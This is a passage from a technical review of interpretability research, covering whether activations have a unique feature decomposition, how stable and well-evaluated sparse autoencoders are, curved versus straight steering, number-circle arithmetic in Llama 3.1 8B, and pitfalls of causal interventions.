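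Researchers could test which measure works best for each use. To predict the side effects of steering, they could compute the ordinary cosine, a covariance-adjusted cosine and an output-based measure for many pairs of concepts, then see which best predicts the effects on new prompts. Repeating this on models trained from different random seeds would show whether the best measure also gives stable angles. The adjusted cosine's extra assumptions would be justified if it predicted the side effects of adjusted steering vectors better than a baseline with shuffled concepts. If the ordinary cosine did just as well for both ordinary and adjusted steering vectors, there would be little practical reason to replace it in the layer tested.

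## Is there one correct decomposition?

Two researchers could agree on the layer, the texts and the inner product and still split the same activations into different features. At least one researcher is wrong if the data and their assumptions allow only one split. But if several splits fit equally well, any list of features partly reflects the researcher's choices or randomness in training.

### Why data alone can't name the axes

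Suppose two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the factors is a round cloud, and rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. The rotated factors,

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

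are independent too, and also have variance 1. Whatever process turns the original factors into pictures or text, another process could start from the rotated factors, undo the rotation and produce exactly the same data. More data won't reveal which pair is the real one.

Other distributions can make a rotation visible. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it produces a diamond. If the data are a linear function of the factors, such differences in shape are enough to recover independent non-Gaussian factors, apart from their order and scale. Comon proved this in 1994 for a method called independent component analysis.

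The ambiguity returns if the data can be any function of the factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any two or more independent factors with a density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave their distribution unchanged. For the square, one way is to stretch each coordinate until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and reverse the stretch. With a 45-degree rotation, the point $(0.84,\ 0.5)$ goes to $(1,\ 0)$, then to $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, and finally to $(0.76,\ 0.76)$, while the centre stays at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. Moving only the first old factor from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore changes both new ones, yet the new factors still fill the square evenly.

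A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two sets of factors, so it must fail to disentangle at least one of them. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), this holds even with infinite data. But the theorem allows for any data-generating process, and real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires inductive biases (assumptions that favour some solutions over others) that suit the data.

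They also tested whether the biases of existing methods were enough to separate the factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They used six methods, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other images. They also found no evidence that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

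### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on sparsity. If two factors are rarely present together, their scatter plot is a cross rather than a round cloud. Most points then have one nonzero coordinate on the original axes but two on rotated axes, so the sparsest description uses the original axes.

This can work even when there are more features than dimensions. If every activation contains exactly two features, the activations lie on planes, one for each pair. In four or more dimensions, two planes normally meet along a line only if they share a feature, and that line is the feature's direction. Given enough activations on each plane, a researcher could find every direction from the intersections. The dictionary must also be incoherent, meaning that its directions overlap little. Otherwise, a combination of a few directions can equal or nearly equal a combination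 of a few others, as in the earlier example with three directions in a plane.

Even a unique decomposition can be hard to find. There are more than $10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 active features from 3,200, so a dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Korznikov and colleagues cite classical results that finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and that the best dictionary isn't unique under weak conditions.

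Extra information about each example can also determine the axes. Suppose we know which of two settings each example comes from. In the first, both Gaussian factors have variance 1. In the second, $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated factors is half the difference between the variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so it is 0 in the first setting but 1.5 in the second. Only the original axes give independent factors in both. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers have used similar information, such as known relations between examples or the order of frames in a video.

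A network may also have to represent the underlying factors in order to do many tasks at once. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, consider a system that receives noisy observations of a point with $D$ coordinates, passed through an unknown non-linear function. It has to answer several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary the point is on. Boundary $i$ consists of the points $x$ with $c_i\cdot x=b_i$, where $c_i$ has length 1. After $t$ observations with noise of size $\sigma$, the correct probability of "yes" is

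$$P_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu-b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt t}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the best estimate of the point and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability therefore gives the distance from $\mu$ to one boundary. Let $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.2$, and let two boundaries run through the origin with $c_1=(1,0)$ and $c_2=(0.6,0.8)$. If both answers are 84% "yes", both distances are 0.2, which is possible only if $\mu=(0.2,\ 0.1)$.

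In general, any system that gives the right probabilities must contain this estimate if there are at least $D$ tasks and their boundaries point in enough different directions. If the system's output function is shaped like a sigmoid, the estimate is also approximately linearly readable, and if there are many more random tasks than coordinates, the coordinates lie along nearly orthogonal directions. The proof requires noise because without it, the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of each boundary a point is on. Recurrent networks and transformers trained on such tasks behaved as predicted, and linear probes could read the coordinates of points outside the range used in training.

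This rules out non-linear scrambling, but it doesn't determine which axes correspond to the factors. If two coordinates can be read linearly along orthogonal directions, so can any rotation of them, and random boundaries don't favour one rotation over another. The tasks would have to favour particular factors, for instance by each depending on only a few. Vafidis and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Lachapelle and others, which also requires a sparsity penalty on the part of the network that makes the predictions. Predicting the next token resembles doing many tasks at once, but the boundaries may not be linear in any small set of factors, so the theorem is suggestive at best for language models.

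### Known features that training misses

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. With such data, researchers can distinguish a lack of uniqueness from a failure of training. When all features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information to identify the features, and ordinary training could find them.

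BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the true features from the same data. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs left about a third of the variance unexplained. The true features, with the right values, would explain all of the variance because the data contained no noise, so the SAEs had found a worse decomposition rather than an equally good alternative.

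When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but even TopK found fewer than half of the features. This result is harder to interpret because the most common features occurred about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000, so both the data and the training may have been insufficient for learning the rarest ones.

The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran the SAEs on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80%, with an average cosine similarity of 0.32.

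### How well do random directions score?

The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues checked these measures by training SAEs with some parts frozen or constrained. One version had fixed random dictionary directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so only the thresholds and decoder were trained. In a third, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

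The best partly random SAE scored close to the fully trained one on three measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on the RAVEL benchmark. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can detect a concept such as sentiment.

These figures come from more than one partly random SAE. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token, in one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

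| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No partly random version matches full training on every measure. Across layers, models and SAE types, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs. The editing scores are also of little use outside the layer in the table, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, and an edit that does nothing scores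 about 0.5.

The design of the SAEs and the tests makes some of the good scores less surprising. An SAE with fixed random directions can still learn when each latent should fire, and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and both the probing and editing tests use labels to select the useful ones.

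The version whose directions stay near their starting points is also less random than it sounds, because the directions can still change a lot in training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, still close to the fully trained score of 0.72.

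The experiment shows that a good score on these measures isn't evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing, because measures that score good and poor dictionaries alike can't show that a trained SAE's dictionary is poor. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the partly random versions and report the differences in scores.

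### Do two training runs agree?

If a layer has one correct decomposition and SAEs find it, retraining with a different random seed should give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

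Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 33,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some meaningful latents that another run would have found.

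Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser rule, counting a latent as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In the TopK SAEs, 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). In SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

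The unstable latents also fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model's predictions. The labels of 39% of unstable latents mentioned word fragments, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Stability is better than interpretability scores at telling trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although the latents' automatic labels could still score well. But finding a latent in several runs doesn't prove that it is correct. For example, absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs could learn the same absorbed latents.

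### Does more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that both SAEs use the same objective, the data is representative, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. Disagreement between runs could therefore come from too little data or from training that gets stuck, even if there is only one best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are solutions that no small change improves.

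Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error would stop training long before the latents stabilized.

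These numbers may overstate the agreement between fully independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The reference is also only another SAE, so a latent that matches it isn't necessarily correct.

More data doesn't seem to remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. One remedy is to pool latents from several runs, keep those that reappear most often, and use them to initialize a new SAE, which is then trained briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

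### Larger dictionaries have different units

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued that latents are not basic units, because feature splitting makes them vary with dictionary size and a second SAE can break them into smaller parts. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree less when their dictionaries are larger.

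Better training wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a layer represents poodles as $(1,\ 0.5)$ and beagles as $(1,\ -0.5)$, and the two are equally common and never occur together. If a dictionary has only one latent, the best direction for it is $(1,\ 0)$, a general "dog" direction that accounts for 80% of the squared length. If it has two, the best choice is one latent per breed, which reconstructs both breeds exactly with one active latent each. Each dictionary is the best for its size, but they have no direction in common.

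Matryoshka SAEs are based on the idea that the real structure is a hierarchy, with "dog" above the breeds, but the researcher still chooses the nested dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose conclude, more modestly, that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Different coverings of the same shape

Defenders of SAEs argue that two runs with different seeds could learn different latents and still represent the same thing. If a concept lies on a curved shape or fills a flat region of several dimensions, many sets of directions can describe it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this argument to Bhalla and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose raise a similar possibility. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, describes SAEs with an average matched cosine of about 0.35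 as "different but equally valid decompositions".

Low similarity alone can't establish this, because it would look the same if each run had failed in its own way. Evenly covered circles are an unlikely cause of low similarity. If two runs each place four or more evenly spaced latents around the same circle, every latent has a partner within 45 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.707 and they count as matching by Gerasimov and colleagues' rule. Regions with more dimensions can produce mismatches. If each run uses a positive and a negative latent for every axis of a $k$-dimensional region, but the axes are rotated between runs, a latent's best cosine with the other run can be as low as $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.41 in six dimensions.

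The best evidence for the reply is that unstable latents occupy similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for those of the others. But by their measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. In GPT-2, 60% is over 450 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two to six that the known curves occupy. This subspace could contain many small shapes, but the measurement doesn't show that it does.

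Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features shared a single plane. Different runs consistently recovered the other 80. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. Crowding features into few dimensions is therefore enough to make latents unstable. But the 20 features were separate directions, so this case had a correct decomposition that the SAEs missed, and the different coverings weren't equally valid. The researchers could recover some of the 20 features by clustering examples in which only one unstable latent fired, so the data contained information that the SAEs hadn't used.

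The labels of unstable latents don't clearly support the reply either. They include word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which are less obvious candidates for a smooth curve than temperature or colour, though spelling features could still share a region of several dimensions.

A good test would compare what the latents do instead of their directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, does this for single latents in image models. Li removes one latent's contribution from a layer and records the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then does the same with the matching latent from another run to get $\delta'$. The pair passes if

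$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

with both sums taken over the same test images. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of latents. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

Researchers could test the reply by extending this to groups of latents in a language model. They would choose a concept with continuous values, such as temperature, and find the latents that jointly represent it in each of several runs. If the runs have covered the same shape in different ways, the effects of removing single latents should differ across runs, but the effects of removing whole groups should be nearly the same. Each group should also reconstruct the same curve, including at temperatures that weren't used to choose the latents. Groups from SAEs with random directions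 would be a control, since a large enough group can fit almost anything.

Researchers would then have to count how many unmatched latents belong to such groups. If most do, counting matched latents greatly understates how well the runs agree, and the group is the unit that reproduces across runs. If only a few do, most of the disagreement has another cause, such as too little data or poor training.

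## Does the model use the geometry that is found?

Even if every training run produced the same decomposition, the network might not use it. Suppose a layer receives a number $x$ and computes three coordinates, which the next layer combines into an output:

$$h=(x,\ 0,\ x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3 .$$

The output is always $x$. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from either the first or the third coordinate, but the output depends on the third and not the first. Decoding can't reveal this difference because the two coordinates always match, but changing one at a time can. The second coordinate is always zero, so there is nothing to decode from it, yet changing it would change the output.

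Swapping the contents of a subspace can show that later layers use the information in it, but not that they use the shape the activations form, because those layers could treat each point on the shape as a separate entry in a lookup table. To find out whether the shape matters, researchers have to move activations along it and away from it, and look for the component that operates on it.

### Straight and curved steering

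Ordinary steering moves an activation along a straight line from $h_0$ to $h_1$. Curved steering moves along the shape instead:

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big),$$

where $u$ is a position along the shape, such as an angle, $s$ converts it into a point in activation space, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1.

On a circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 78% closer to the centre than either day is. It is also much closer to the centre than the activations for Gupta and colleagues' sentences about an uncertain day, so activations like it may never occur in normal use. The curved path stays on the circle and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

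The simplest test is Goodfire's network that predicts frames of a car in a valley, where only curved steering moved the car smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why straight steering makes the car jump. The network's 64-dimensional image codes form a curve that folds back on itself, so the codes for the car at the left wall and at the goal on the right are close together. A straight line can therefore cut across from one part of the curve to another.

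They also report that distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances in "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the distances in behaviour come from the same activations as the distances along the curve. They calculated behaviour as a probability for each car position, based on how close the image code was to the average code for that position. The predicted frames are better evidence because the network itself produced them.

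### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in a language model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over these numbers, which they compared with the true one. The two matched closely after about 100 numbers.

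With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. Changing the standard deviation with the mean fixed gave a second curve. Linear probes classified the mean with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means, so a single direction doesn't distinguish means across the whole range.

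The model also changes its estimate of the spread as evidence comes in. When the mean of the list switched abruptly from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean caught up quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. A good intervention on the mean should not change the spread.

To move the model's mean from 300 to 500, they added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predictions reached the right mean, but their spread became much too large. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread near 100. They show this comparison in plots but don't give a summary number.

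It isn't obvious that the straight path should fail. They steered at the last layer, where the scores for the next token are nearly a linear function of the activation. If those scores followed the normal curve exactly, averaging them would work perfectly:

$$-\tfrac12\left[\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\cdot100^2}+\frac{(x-700)^2}{2\cdot100^2}\right]=-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot100^2}-2 .$$

This is a normal curve with a mean of 500 and the original spread. The model's scores must depart from the ideal somewhere, and the tails are a likely place. For a mean of 300, the score at 700 should be 8 below the peak. If the scores level off at 5 below the peak, the averaged scores at 300 and 700 are only 0.5 below the score at 500 instead of 2, and the prediction becomes much flatter. So the curvature may reflect how the model scores unlikely numbers as much as how it represents means.

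Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and spread by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other. The predictions did not match the true activations. This counts against descriptions in which each concept contributes its own point and the contributions add up, at least for these two quantities.

### Do activations and outputs have the same shape?

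Wurgaft and colleagues ran a larger comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

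For each pair of answers, they steered from one to the other through 50 intermediate points and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ was

$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is 0 if they are identical. They also ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from a path along the output curve, they searched for activations that would produce it and checked whether these followed the activation curve, where an $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect fit.

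| Answers | Departure from output curve, curved steering | Departure, straight steering | Fit to activation curve, path found from outputs | Fit, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved steering departed about 2.8 times less from the model's normal outputs. Part of this advantage follows from the method. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for Wednesday, which normally makes the model answer "Wednesday", so a path along the curve from Tuesday to Friday must pass through Wednesday and Thursday. The reverse experiment is more informative because its search started from outputs and didn't have to return to the activation curve.

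They repeated the steering with arrangements that the model could learn only from the prompt. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk between neighbouring words. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position in one direction of the grid but not the other. The training data can't have contained this arrangement, so word co-occurrence in training doesn't directly explain the sheet.

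These experiments are good evidence that the curve is a better guide to the model's outputs than a straight line. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the concepts on the curve are the answers, so the results don't show whether the model used a circle to work out the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues list manipulating intermediate variables as future work. They also needed to know the order of the answers to fit their curves. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the shape from activations without labels.

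### An adding machine made of circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles for ordinary numbers. It then converts 14 into February. It does not use its circle of months, where half a turn would give the answer.

They first located the calculation with distributed alignment search. At the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months to add worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The same happened for weekdays, hours and plain sums. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer month or weekday at that token until layers 22 to 25,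 well after the model had combined the inputs.

Swaps between different tasks confirmed that the intermediate result is a number. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. When the model got a month question wrong, 63% of these swaps still produced the correct sum, so the mistake often came later, when the model turned the number into a month.

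The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period $T$, the number $n$ lies at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T)\big).$$

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10, but on the circle with period 20, 14 lies opposite the other two. The circles also explain why the model sometimes wrongly answered 114 when Feucht and colleagues copied 14 into a sum. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle.

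The addition was traced to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

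Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of them first passed through a nonlinear function. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. For example, one reading of a period-5 neuron responds to hours divisible by 5, and the other responds to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The output vectors of the neurons in a group then add up to a vector that points to the position of the sum.

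This is much stronger evidence of use than a swap alone, because it includes the components that do the adding. It also changes how to read the earlier date-arithmetic experiments, since this model doesn't compute the answer by rotating the circle that represents the starting day. The visible circle of months reappears near the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered along it, but it has no apparent role in the addition.

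Part of the mechanism is still unexplained. Feucht and colleagues had to make the number circles ten times larger than normal to steer the answer by setting positions on them. This suggests that the model also represents the sum in some other form. They didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only forward addition in one model.

### When a single vector fails

A steering vector for a behaviour such as agreeableness can work on average but have the opposite effect on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) looks for measures that predict this. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about the personality and behaviour of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each question, Braun recorded the model's activation with the answer that matches the behaviour and with the other answer, then subtracted the second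 from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

Two measures predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The first is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences $(1,\ 0.2)$ and $(1,\ -0.2)$, and another gives $(1,\ 3)$ and $(1,\ -3)$. Both have the steering vector $(1,\ 0)$, but the average cosine is 0.98 for the first and 0.32 for the second. In the second case, the vector describes neither example well.

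The other measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on that line and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. The more the groups overlap, the less reliable the steering.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour. *Curveball Steering* (2026) supports this. It divided activations from questions about accepting correction into clusters and computed a vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one, so the best direction depended on where the activation started. But a low average cosine similarity could also come from the model not using some of the differences between questions. Braun found that seven prompt styles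 gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered similarly well. These vectors may share the part that affects behaviour and differ mainly in parts that later layers don't use.

Leaving the natural range of activations may also explain why strong steering damages the text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in which a model's abilities decline as steering moves activations away from the manifold. The formula assumes the manifold exists, so a good fit wouldn't establish that the model has one.

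### What activates a latent and what the latent does

A label for a sparse autoencoder latent usually describes the texts that activate it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured what each latent does. They took Gemma 2 2B, removed one latent at a time from the autoencoder's reconstruction at layer 12, and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Repeating this for every context $c$ in which latent $j$ was active gave a cloud of effects:

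$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\text{scores without latent }j-\text{scores with latent }j .$$

Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction at layer 12, scaled by how active the latent is. Across three types of autoencoder, however, the effects of removing one latent rarely all pointed in the same direction, so later layers usually processed the subtracted direction differently in different places.

Hoang and colleagues call a latent "value-like" if it is tied to a fixed fact, such as a city's country, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one, while pointer-like latents mostly had effects scattered over many directions.

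The search for pointer-like latents used tasks such as repeating a random sequence, applying made-up rules and translating words from examples, and kept latents that were active in at least 90% of the prompts. This left between 4 and 78 per task. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, removing 20 of these latents cut accuracy on the made-up rules from 100% to 18%, while removing 20 others with similar activity left it at 92% on average. The effects were smaller in the ReLU autoencoder, where removing the five latents for sequence copying lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

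A latent can have a consistent role even if its effect on the output is scattered. For example, a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in the next. The score changes then have little in common, although the operation is the same. For such latents, an interchange test would be a better way to look for consistency than next-token scores, because it could check whether the latent determines which earlier word the model copies, whatever the word is.

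### Waking up a path that is normally inactive

An intervention can also mislead, because a swap can produce the right answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*).

The three-coordinate layer from the start of the section is enough to show how. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. The output uses only the third coordinate in practice. Now swap the part of the activation along the diagonal of the plane formed by the first two coordinates, the direction $(1,1,0)$. The base activation changes by

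$$\frac{(4,0,4)\cdot(1,1,0)}{2}\,(1,1,0)=(2,2,0),$$

which gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for the source. By the usual measure, this direction represents $x$ perfectly.

Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero for both inputs. Swapping along the direction that combines them carries the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate into the second. This changes the output through a path that is inactive on every natural input. A search such as distributed alignment search can easily find a direction like this, since it optimizes only for changing the answer correctly. Makelov and colleagues found one in an MLP of GPT-2 Small on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Much of its effect disappeared when they removed the part that the MLP's output weights ignore.

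Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that good explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. A network that adds two numbers illustrates the first point. Suppose its activation is $(a,b)$ and its output is $a+b$, with base activation $(2,3)$ and source activation $(4,1)$. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(4,3)$ and an output of 7, which is correct if that coordinate stores $a$. But the base and source differ only along $(1,-1)$, a direction that the output ignores, and the swap changes the output only through its component along $(1,1)$, where the base and source are equal. The explanation that the first coordinate stores $a$ therefore meets the definition of an illusion, even though it is correct.

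The swap gives the addition network the activation $(4,3)$, which it also produces whenever it adds 4 and 3. In the other network, the swap gives $(3,2,1)$, which never occurs naturally because the second coordinate is always zero. Researchers can therefore check whether the altered activation resembles natural ones. Steering along a fitted curve is meant to preserve this resemblance. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* makes a related distinction between harmless departures from natural activations and those that activate hidden pathways. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, however, researchers can easily miss a small component along a normally inactive direction.

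### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more general objection is that the definition of causal abstraction allows any translation between a network's activations and a program's variables, although distributed alignment search uses only a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted.

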